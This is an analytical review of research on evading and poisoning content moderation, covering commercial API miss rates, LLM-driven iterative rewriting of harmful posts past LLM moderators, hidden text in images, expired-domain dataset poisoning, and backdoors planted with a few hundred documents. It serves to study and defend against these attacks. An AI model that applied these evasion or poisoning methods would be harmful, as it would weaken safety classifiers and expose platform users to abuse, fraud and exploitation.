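Some hateful text gets through without any editing. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of English text already labelled as hateful or harmless, and counted how often the services missed hateful text and how often they flagged harmless text.

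Two of the collections show how much the type of text matters. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied hate.

| Service | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
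| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

All five services missed more hate when it was implied than when it was explicit. OpenAI's service and Perspective missed over half of the implied hate, so someone who writes in stereotypes and insinuations may not need to disguise the text to get it past them.

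Google's service missed hateful text least often in both collections, but it also flagged at least half of the harmless text. Studies of evasion usually report only how often a service misses hateful text, so a service that blocked every message would get a perfect score.

Thresholds explain some of the misses. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4 percent of the hateful text and flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless text. But when a randomly chosen hateful text is compared with a randomly chosen harmless one, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83 percent of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught much more of the hateful text, but it would also have flagged more of the harmless text.

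To find other causes of error, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misjudged texts and measured how the scores changed. They then read a sample of 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, implied hate accounted for 19 to 28 percent of these, and unfamiliar names for the targeted group accounted for another 8 to 15 percent. Spelling variations accounted for no more than 3 percent, but the collections weren't designed to contain deliberate misspellings, so the low figure doesn't show that misspelling fails as an attack.

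The same reliance on individual words caused many of the false alarms. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" raised the scores of harmless sentences, and the services often flagged replies that criticised hate speech. Positive words such as "health" and "lucky" lowered the scores of hateful sentences and helped them pass.

These error rates are for the products as they were in mid-2024. OpenAI has since introduced its omni-moderation model, and Azure Content Moderator is the older of Microsoft's two services.

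### Repeated rewriting by a language model

People trying to evade moderation can change a blocked post and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, automated this process. It began with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-services platforms that had passed moderation before users reported them. The posts contained abuse, pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, or directed people to contacts outside the platform.

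The researchers grouped the posts by meaning into 229 clusters and used one rewriting strategy for each cluster. Each round had four steps:

1. A language model rewrote all the posts in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The model under test decided whether to block each rewritten post.
3. A comparison model rated from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning had survived.
4. Another model examined the failures and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored better.

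DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model, performed every step except moderation. A rewritten post counted as a success if it passed moderation and scored at least 3 for meaning. After twelve rounds, the success rate against seven leading language models averaged 80.3 percent, ranging from 73.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8 percent for GLM 5.1. By category, the success rate was lowest for abuse, at 62.5 percent, and highest for pornography, at 91.7 percent.

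When the researchers sent the same posts unchanged, the seven models missed 38.4 percent of them on average, according to an appendix. These posts had already gotten past a platform's moderation, so the models did well to catch more than 60 percent of them, and the miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary harmful posts.

The 80.3 percent is a share of all the posts, including those that the models missed at the start. Even if every one of those still counted as a success after rewriting, the attack success rate on the flagged posts would be

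$$\frac{80.3-38.4}{100-38.4}\approx 68\%$$

so rewriting clearly had a large effect. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of repeated feedback from that of rewriting a post once, though success rose fastest in the early rounds.

An attacker who can't practise on the platform's own model should expect less. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 of the final rewritten posts for each of three models and sent them to the other two:

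| Model under test | Missed when unchanged | Success after rewriting against another model | Success after rewriting against this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

Practising on another model raised success by about 14 to 21 percentage points over sending the posts unchanged. Practising on the target itself raised it by roughly twice as much, though that figure may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose each strategy and measured its success on the same posts.

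### How far the 80 percent figure applies

The seven targets were general-purpose models instructed to moderate, not moderation APIs. Their instructions were to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. The same instructions applied to the unchanged posts, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But rewritten posts are more ambiguous than the originals, so this rule probably helped them more. Jian and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so it's hard to judge whether a stricter rule would have been practical.

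A model trained specifically for moderation might do better, but the study gives little reason to expect this from a small amount of training. When the researchers trained three much smaller models on 5,000 real posts labelled by experts, the attack's success rate fell by about three percentage points for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

The ways to rewrite text also depend on the language. Chinese writers can split a character into its parts or replace it with one that sounds the same, and English has no close equivalent of splitting a character. The researchers argue that the general problem exists in every language, but acknowledge that their particular patterns may not carry over to others.

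A more serious weakness is the method of judging whether the meaning survived. The comparison model had both the original and rewritten posts, whereas an ordinary reader would have only the rewritten one. The model could therefore rate the meaning as preserved even if few people would understand the rewritten post on its own.

Human reviewers checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation. They found that the harmful meaning survived in 84 percent of the posts the comparison model had approved (228 of 272) and 77 percent of those it had rejected (128 of 166). The model's rating was therefore almost useless for identifying which posts had kept their harmful meaning.

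Jian and colleagues interpret their success rate as a conservative lower bound because the model rejected so many posts that people could still understand. That doesn't follow. They deliberately sampled equal numbers of posts with high and low ratings, whereas in the full results the approved posts far outnumber the rest. If the reviewers' percentages hold for the seven leading models, about 67 percent of all posts would be real successes that the comparison model had approved:

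$$0.803\times 0.838\approx 0.67$$

The posts it rejected could add at most 15 percentage points, and only if all of the remaining 19.7 percent had passed moderation:

$$0.197\times 0.771\approx 0.15$$

The true rate would then be between about 67 and 82 percent, which puts 80.3 percent near the top of the range.

The choice of rewriting model made an even bigger difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 73.0 percent of the time with DeepSeek's model as the rewriter, 39.9 percent with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and 12.3 percent with GPT-5.5. Gemini missed 37.1 percent of the original posts, so Qwen's rewriting helped very little and GPT-5.5's was much worse than leaving the posts unchanged.

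GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because it wouldn't cooperate. For 79.5 percent of the posts it refused, gave a warning or wrote a version that broke no rules. Of the remaining 20.5 percent, about 60 percent succeeded:

$$\frac{12.29}{100-79.49}\approx 0.60$$

The model that refused some requests may have attempted only the easier posts, but it could evidently write text that would get past Gemini. Its refusals protect a platform only if attackers can't find another capable model that complies, and DeepSeek's was one.

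### Messages that people notice and models miss

Typography can hide a message from a model while keeping it easy for people to read. Yang and colleagues placed short harmful messages inside friendly reviews and used layout and visual emphasis to make the harmful words stand out. A moderation model receives the text as a sequence of characters, so it may miss what a reader sees at a glance.

The study tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial APIs. The table shows the range of detection rates across five categories of harmful text when the attacker had only one attempt.

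| Service | Flagged when sent alone | Flagged inside a review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

At these detection rates, a ban after ten flagged posts would hardly hinder an attacker. Even at Azure's highest rate, five posts would get through for every one flagged.

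Much of the effect may come from the friendly text rather than the typography. About 70 percent of messages got past Perspective when the researchers only mixed the harmful words into a review, and 99 percent did after they added emphasis. Perspective scores plain text, which can't contain highlighting, so the increase presumably came from the characters that marked the emphasis. If a platform removed those characters before calling the API, the rate might be closer to 70 percent.

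This study, unusually, tested readers as well as models. In the main round, 250 people looked at the altered reviews on their phones, and 92 percent recognised the harmful content in the layout used for the table. They knew to look for something harmful, and the researchers accept that people would be less alert in everyday use. But the participants weren't just guessing, since people in separate surveys reported harmful content in only about 3 percent of entirely harmless texts.

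When a message is in an image, a moderation service also has to read it. OpenAI's hate categories score only text, so they miss even an undisguised hateful sentence in a picture. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models that should be able to read such sentences. They collected or generated 1,700 images containing harmful text that was, for example, tiny, faint, partly covered or worked into a landscape. For every image, at least two of three reviewers had to agree on what the text said.

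When instructed to transcribe any text and then judge whether the image was safe, GPT-5 passed 98.6 percent of the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5 percent. The open Qwen3-VL models passed between 88 and 92 percent, and the largest was hardly better than the smallest.

The models often couldn't read the words. GPT-5 transcribed the harmful text in only 21.6 percent of the images, and in 0.3 percent of those that formed letters out of scenery. Even when the models could read the text, they didn't always flag the image. When the message appeared on an everyday object such as a receipt, GPT-5 transcribed it 58 percent of the time but approved 99 percent of the images.

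Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the harmless surroundings distracted the models from the meaning. That may be right, but the models might have passed some of the messages even in plain black type on a white background. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the 98.6 percent is due to the disguise.

The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model on half of the images and an equal number of safe ones, then tested it on the rest. The share of harmful images it passed fell from 95.0 to 13.5 percent, but the share whose text it transcribed rose only from 24.8 to 34.9 percent. The researchers suspect the model mostly learned what images with hidden text look like. It also blocked 8.2 percent of safe images, up from 1.6, and an attacker with a new style of disguise might get past it again.

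## Whether moderation services can be poisoned

A poisoning attack changes the moderation model itself, rather than getting a picture or message past it as an evasion attack does. There seems to be no published case of anyone successfully poisoning a provider's own moderation model. The closest evidence comes from spam filters, models that researchers trained themselves, and a general image service that researchers used as paying customers would.

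An outsider could poison the training data by sending false reports, planting material on websites that developers collect data from, or slipping images into the set a customer uploads to train a custom model. The goal could be to make the model miss harmful content or block harmless content. An attacker might also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

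### User reports and feedback

If users can mark a blocked message as harmless and the provider trains on those reports, the users are in effect labelling training data. An attacker needs enough accounts for the false labels to make up a noticeable share of that data.

Advanced spammer groups have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview drawn from work on Google's own defences, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

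Bursztein recommends that providers limit how many training examples come from any one user or small group, run a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and refuse to launch it unless it handles a fixed set of test examples correctly. These measures should catch a broad shift in the filter, but they could easily miss an error confined to one picture or phrase that isn't in the test set.

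Estimates of the damage from poisoning vary widely. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. An attacker could also stop chosen emails from reaching a victim. *SpamDam* (2024) tested a detector of spam text messages that learns from reports people post on social networks. False reports about harmless messages reduced the share of spam it caught by at most 1.60 percent. The attacker in that test knew nothing about the detector, while the SpamBayes attack exploited the way the filter learned.

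There is little evidence that moderation services can be poisoned. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective's website invited users to correct its scores, and warned that false corrections might train it to give certain phrases low toxicity scores. They didn't test this, and Perspective may not have trained on the corrections without review. If experts label all the user data that a provider such as OpenAI trains on, an attacker can influence which examples the experts see but not how they label them.

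The closest laboratory result comes from *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Retraining on data that was 1 percent poisoned made Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, miss up to 96 percent of the harmful requests in a test.

### Two public campaigns in 2016

In 2016 Jigsaw was developing Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective. Users of the message board 4chan responded with "Operation Google", replacing slurs with ordinary words such as "Google" and "Skittle". According to BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, they hoped to make Google filter out its own name. The Daily Dot's Andrew Couts pointed out that the code was never meant to be secret, at least at first. That fits a poisoning attack, because a model could learn the new meanings only if people used the words in ways that made those meanings clear.

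*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) treats the campaign as a deliberate attack on Perspective, although the campaign began before Perspective's public launch. There is no known measurement of its effect on any model. Replacing a slur with a company's name is also ordinary coded language, which can evade a filter without changing it.

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot rather than a moderation model, is a more famous but even less certain case. Within 24 hours of its launch on Twitter in 2016, users had got it to post offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but, as PCWorld reported, didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people suspected that users had told Tay to "repeat after me". That would be poisoning only if Tay also learned the phrases and used them later, as some believed it did.

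### Material from the web

Many developers train image models on collections such as LAION-400M, which is a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. Developers have to download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some of the expired domains in ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

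They also tested what this could do to a filter, using a private copy of the dataset. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses the encoder CLIP to compare each picture with a list of forbidden concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers took 1,000 images that had unsafe captions, about 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and replaced them with copies of that picture. When they trained a new encoder on the altered data, the filter flagged nine of the ten harmless pictures.

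This matters for moderation because a detector built on a public encoder inherits whatever the encoder has learned. The test made a filter block harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues didn't try to get harmful pictures through, but that may be possible, since they made the encoder give six of ten other pictures a wrong label of their choice.

Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a vandal could edit an article just before a snapshot, which would keep the false text even if someone corrected the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and limits on editing would probably reduce that. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections made in that time would catch about 90 percent of malicious edits.

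The maintainers of a picture dataset can publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that developers can discard any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But many pictures change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A provider that collects new pictures has no earlier hashes to compare them with.

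Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Researchers have often measured poison as a percentage, which makes large models look safer because they train on more data.

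The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a poisoned document had 1,680 on average. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the data. For this model, that would have meant

$$\frac{0.001\times 260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680}\approx 155{,}000\text{ documents}$$

so the attack needed about 600 times fewer than that assumption implied. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further through OpenAI's API, which customers can use to adapt a model to their own data.

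These backdoors were narrow, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the ones planted in early training would survive the safety training that companies add before release. In one experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Adding clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then added correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The classifier labelled new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. When the researchers added 9,000 normal, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

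A simplified version of their explanation uses two weights. Suppose the model gives weight $a$ to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 and weight $b$ to the patch, and answers "7" when the weights of the features present add up to 1. The poisoned images require only

$$a+b=1$$

which the model can satisfy by ignoring the patch, with $a=1$ and $b=0$. The clean images show that the shapes alone don't mean 7, so $a=0$. That leaves $b=1$, and the patch has become a trigger that works on other digits too.

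A provider that tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone might therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they didn't test a moderation model. The backdoor still required some minimum number of poisoned examples.

### Data that customers upload

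A platform that trains a custom model, such as one of AWS's adapters, might take the training pictures from its users' uploads. An attacker would have to get poisoned pictures into that set and past whoever labels them. With AWS's minimum of 20 pictures, one poisoned picture would be 5 percent of the data. The platform can check the labels and test the model on pictures from a source it trusts.

A correctly labelled picture can still poison a model, so checking labels isn't enough. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of pictures. Suppose an attacker wants the model to call one photograph of a bird a dog. Adding that photograph to the training data with the label "dog" might work, but a person checking the labels would notice. The attacker instead makes faint changes to real photographs of dogs, so that training on them pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction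 as the mislabelled bird would. These photographs pass the check because their labels are correct. After training, the model still recognises other birds but calls that one a dog.

Two teams tried poisoning Google's Cloud AutoML Vision, a service that trains an image classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing the model's design. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a research collection of small pictures in ten classes, to train 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 250 of the 50,000 training pictures altered, more than 15 percent of the models classified their target bird as a dog. That is only a handful of models, but the attackers had prepared the altered pictures on a different model and knew nothing about Google's.

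In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 0.1 percent of ImageNet's more than one million training photographs to attack a model whose design was hidden from them. In five training runs with one target picture, the attacker's label was always among the model's top five answers but came first only once. On a model they had trained themselves, with a design they knew, they succeeded 80 percent of the time with half as much poison and fainter changes. Hiding the model therefore seems to help against poisoning too, though five runs with one picture are very little evidence.

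In both studies the researchers uploaded the poisoned data to the service themselves. They showed that Google's training process didn't neutralise the poison, but not how an outsider would get it into someone else's data.

If poisoned data did get in, the platform would struggle to find it. Geiping and colleagues report that filters designed to remove unusual training pictures did little better than guessing, because the model represented poisoned pictures much like clean ones. Another defence, differential privacy, limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Using it to reduce the attack's success below 15 percent lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percent.

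### What the lack of a known case means

If someone had poisoned a moderation service, we probably wouldn't know. Outsiders can't see when a provider retrains its model or on what data, and they would struggle to tell a planted error from an ordinary one. Attacks like those on AutoML leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so even the provider might not notice. Providers rarely publish such incidents, and Bursztein described attempts on Gmail but left out the results. Researchers have good reason not to poison a live service, since doing so would harm its customers.

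An invented example shows how little the silence tells us. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that someone has poisoned a major moderation service, and that the public would hear about 5 percent of such cases. Having heard nothing, we should lower our estimate to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90}\approx 9.5\%$$

If the public would hear about 90 percent of cases, the same silence would lower it to about 1 percent.

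Opinions about the risk are also divided. According to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), the companies in a survey of 28 organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Raff and colleagues, however, consider black-box poisoning unrealistic for the average company. A large moderation provider gives attackers a route to more valuable customers than an average company does, but it probably also has more staff to check its data.

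### Poisoning compared with evasion

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing for a simple edit, and often less than a dollar in API queries for an optimised attack | From $60 a year for expired domains to the cost of running many accounts, and sometimes hours of computing |
| Delay | Usually minutes or hours | Until the provider collects the data, retrains the model and releases it |
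| Certainty | The attacker can test the item on the API before posting it | The attacker may never learn whether the provider used the data, and can test the result only after release |
| Reach | One item, or every item on which the same edit works | Every customer of a shared model until the provider fixes it, or one customer of a custom model |

For someone who wants to post an advertisement today, evasion is clearly better than poisoning. Poisoning makes more sense for groups like the spammers who target Gmail, who send so many messages that even a small shift in the filter could be profitable, and who already have the accounts to keep trying. It also suits someone who wants a service to block a competitor's pictures or a company's name, which disguising one's own posts can't achieve.

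## Whether getting past the API means getting past the platform

A platform may still block a picture that passes a moderation API, or publish one that the API would have flagged. None of the studies of commercial services described so far tested its altered pictures on a live platform. The evidence here comes instead from material that researchers found already online and from the platforms' own figures.

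### What else stands between an upload and its audience

Before publishing an upload, a platform can compare it with material it has already removed. An ordinary file hash finds only exact copies, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which come out similar for pictures that look similar. The one that Yuan and colleagues used in their study of pornographic advertising turns each picture into 128 bits, and the distance between two pictures is the share of bits that differ:

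$$d=\frac{\text{number of differing bits}}{128}$$

Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.5 because around half their bits match by chance. The comparison doesn't use the moderation model, but it can only detect copies of pictures that have already been removed.

The platform also has information about the account that is posting. An account that posts the same link in fifty forums within an hour looks suspicious whatever its pictures show. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes detection based on behaviour and technical signals, which is meant to work no matter how convincing the content is. Engineers at Facebook have described combining many weak signals into one confident decision. The company has also classified accounts by the behaviour of the accounts they are connected to, which a spammer can't change as easily as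 a picture.

A platform can limit who sees a post by leaving it out of recommendations, or by showing it only to its author, as Facebook has done with accounts suspected of phishing. The author then believes the post got through. This would mislead an attacker using a decision-based attack, which needs a correct answer to each query.

After publication, the platform relies partly on users to report what moderation missed. The posts used in EvoHarmBench had passed moderation before users reported them. According to @Scale's *How to utilize user generated feedback to fight spam*, Facebook has looked for patterns in reports, such as a sudden rise in one place or for one type of content, to discover new kinds of spam. It then fed what it learned back into its automated systems.

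Human reviewers often handle the difficult cases, but they make mistakes too. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports early tests in which AI systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. These are Meta's own figures, and the company doesn't say how many posts the tests covered.

### Why the API's success rate can be too high or too low

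Let $s$ be the share of altered pictures that pass the API, $b$ the share of those that the platform's other checks block, and $l$ the share of flagged pictures that the platform publishes anyway. The share that the platform publishes is

$$s(1-b)+(1-s)\,l$$

If the platform blocks everything the API flags, $l$ is 0 and the attacker does no better on the platform than on the API. The attacker does better on the platform when $(1-s)\,l$ is greater than $sb$. Suppose the other checks stop half of what gets past the API. With an edit that works on 4 percent of pictures, the platform publishes more than 4 percent if it lets through more than about 2.1 percent of the flagged ones. With an edit that works on 30 percent, it would have to let through more than about 21 percent of the flagged ones to publish more than 30 percent. So when an edit rarely gets past the API, the attacker can do better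 on a platform that lets through even a small share of flagged pictures.

A platform might publish flagged material because it publishes first and checks later, because a reviewer approves the material by mistake, or because it blocks only when the model is very confident. Meta seems to have done the last of these with advertisements. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes internal documents showing that the company's systems blocked an advertisement only when they rated it at least 95 percent likely to be fraudulent. An advertisement rated 90 percent likely to be fraudulent would count as caught in most tests of an API, yet it would have run on Facebook. The documents concern fraud, and Meta may use other thresholds for nudity or violence. Meta also had a reason to be lenient, since scam and illegal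 advertisements reportedly generated up to 10 percent of its annual revenue.

### Altered pictures on two Chinese platforms

Yuan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what evaders actually post. Between March and August 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a large forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both prohibit explicit content. An ordinary detector would have been little use for searching these images, because the researchers wanted the pictures that detectors miss. They built a tool called Malèna around two things an advertiser can't easily give up, which are the contact details and some recognisable sexual content. It works in four steps:

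1. It discards any picture without text or a QR code.
2. It finds the people in the picture and separates them from the background.
3. It checks each person for explicit content, so that noise elsewhere in the picture matters less.
4. It runs what remains through four detectors and keeps a picture only if at least one of them missed it.

Malèna found 4,353 altered advertisements, or about one in every 930 images. In a test on 250 known examples and 250 other pictures, it found 212 of the examples and wrongly flagged 21 of the other pictures. At that error rate, four million images would have produced about 340,000 false reports, so either the other pictures in the test must have been unusually difficult or people must have removed false reports afterwards. The paper calls its finds "confirmed", which suggests that someone checked them.

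The researchers sorted the alterations into seven kinds. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because advertisers often used more than one kind in a picture, and 816 pictures had at least three.

| Alteration | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture, for example with a sticker | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
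| Changed colours, including greyscale | 160 | 3.7% |
| An added texture, such as brick | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaying another picture | 46 | 1.0% |

Noise was far more common than colour changes. This fits the later tests on commercial services, where noise usually worked much better than greyscale. But the collection included only pictures that got past at least one detector, so we can't tell from the table whether advertisers rarely changed the colours or often did so and failed.

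The same rule affects the detectors' results:

| Detector | Altered advertisements flagged, out of 4,353 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's open model | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

(The paper prints 30.9 percent for Google, which doesn't match its own count.)

These rates understate how well the detectors handle altered pornography in general, because the collection leaves out every picture that all four caught. If it had also included 4,353 such pictures, Google's rate would have been 65 percent. The researchers also altered 250 ordinary pornographic pictures themselves, using five of the techniques at four settings each, and tested Google's and Yahoo's detectors on them. All five techniques could weaken detection. Google's detector was more robust to blur and transparency, and Yahoo's to noise.

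Using several detectors together helps less than we might expect. If the four made unrelated mistakes, the share of pictures that got past all of them would be about

$$0.699\times 0.645\times 0.603\times 0.715\approx 0.19$$

The actual share was 35.6 percent, so a picture that fools one detector is more likely than average to fool the others. Adding a second image model gives a platform some protection, but a check on something other than the picture's content would be less likely to fail on the same uploads.

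The results also show a platform that was laxer than the API. Baidu's commercial detector flagged 1,546 of the 4,353 advertisements. Only 958 of the 4,353 came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged ones were on Baidu's own forum, Tieba. Perhaps Tieba used a different model, or checked pictures only after publishing them. In a test of Baidu's API, those pictures would count as failed evasions, even though they had reached the forum.

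The findings may apply less well outside China. In a smaller search of about 80,000 images on Twitter, the researchers found only six altered advertisements. They attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on pornography, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise it.

### What happened to the advertisers' accounts

Yuan and colleagues traced the pictures to 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo. By August 30, 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts, or 89 percent, while 399 of the Weibo accounts were still active. The researchers had stopped collecting from Tieba in mid-July but from Weibo only five days before the count, so Weibo had much less time to act, and the difference doesn't show that it was more lenient. They don't say whether Baidu acted because of the pictures.

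Many of the surviving accounts seemed to belong to ordinary people. The researchers identified 377 that advertisers had probably hijacked. Banning a hijacked account punishes its real owner and is less of a loss to the advertiser. Advertisers also reduced their risk by using many accounts and pictures. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 different pictures in three months, and 1,238 of them were altered versions of a single original. But the QR codes in all the pictures led to just 19 web addresses.

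Some of the advertisers also disguised their QR codes, evidently to get past more than the image detector. The study found 1,430 QR codes in the Tieba pictures. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of them, but they still worked in WeChat, the app that customers would use.

Once a picture got through, users could post it again. On Tieba, 251 users posted one picture 4,171 times across 48 forums. If Baidu had removed the first copy and kept its hash, matching against known material should have stopped nearly all of those copies.

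### Evidence from the security industry

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector to find out whether attackers use gradients. The detector uses a many-layered deep learning model, the kind that optimised attacks usually target, to recognise web pages that imitate real ones and steal passwords. In July 2022, it classified some 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts.

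The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others by hand and found evasion techniques that have been known for decades, but no signs that attackers had used gradients.

However, their sample consists only of pages that the detector was unsure about. A decision-based attack usually stops just past the detector's decision boundary, so the sample might well have included pages from such attacks. An attacker who could see scores might have continued until the detector was confident that the page was harmless, and the experts would then never have received it.

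The paper also describes Facebook's layered spam filter, whose first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker who sends hundreds of near-identical pictures could therefore lose their account before the deep learning model has examined many of them.

Research has concentrated on that last layer. The team reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Only three stated the cost of an attack or defence in money. In the 2021 phishing contest mentioned earlier, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

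Practitioners seem to share Apruzzese and colleagues' view. The 2022 seminar that led to their paper opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning, and they concluded from it that most didn't regard these attacks as a problem. The survey is useful evidence about companies' priorities, but practitioners can only report attacks that somebody noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so it isn't independent support.

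### Figures from the platforms

Copies of the Christchurch video are probably the best-known test of a platform's defences. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload. So up to 300,000 copies, a fifth of those removed, got past the upload checks. These figures leave out any copies that Facebook didn't find.

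Facebook counted more than 800 visibly different versions of the video. It said that some people edited the video deliberately to defeat detection, while others made matching harder unintentionally, for example by filming a screen. None of these changes required an optimised attack. Speed also mattered. The first report of the original came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and about 4,000 people had viewed it by the time Facebook removed it.

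Success on a platform therefore depends partly on how long the content stays up. An advertisement that is removed after an hour may already have earned back its cost, whereas a test of an API shows only whether a picture passes or fails.

Paid advertisements show that several layers of moderation can fail together. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) counted more than 300 such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram during the year. They reached over 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half by September 1 and took down the rest after an outside alert. We can't tell from this count how often Meta's systems succeed, because we don't know how many similar advertisements they blocked.

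Meta says that it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97 percent of it before any user reported it, according to Baller Alert's *Child Safety Tools*. That percentage covers only content that Meta eventually found, so it would not change if Meta's systems and users both missed something.

In the same October 2026 announcement, Meta described an AI agent that probes the company's defences for weaknesses. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation*, also reports that Meta is testing its safety systems against evasion tactics. A company can test its whole system this way, which outsiders generally can't do without breaking its rules. But the coverage gives no success rate for the agent, so we can't compare its results with those of the published attacks on APIs.

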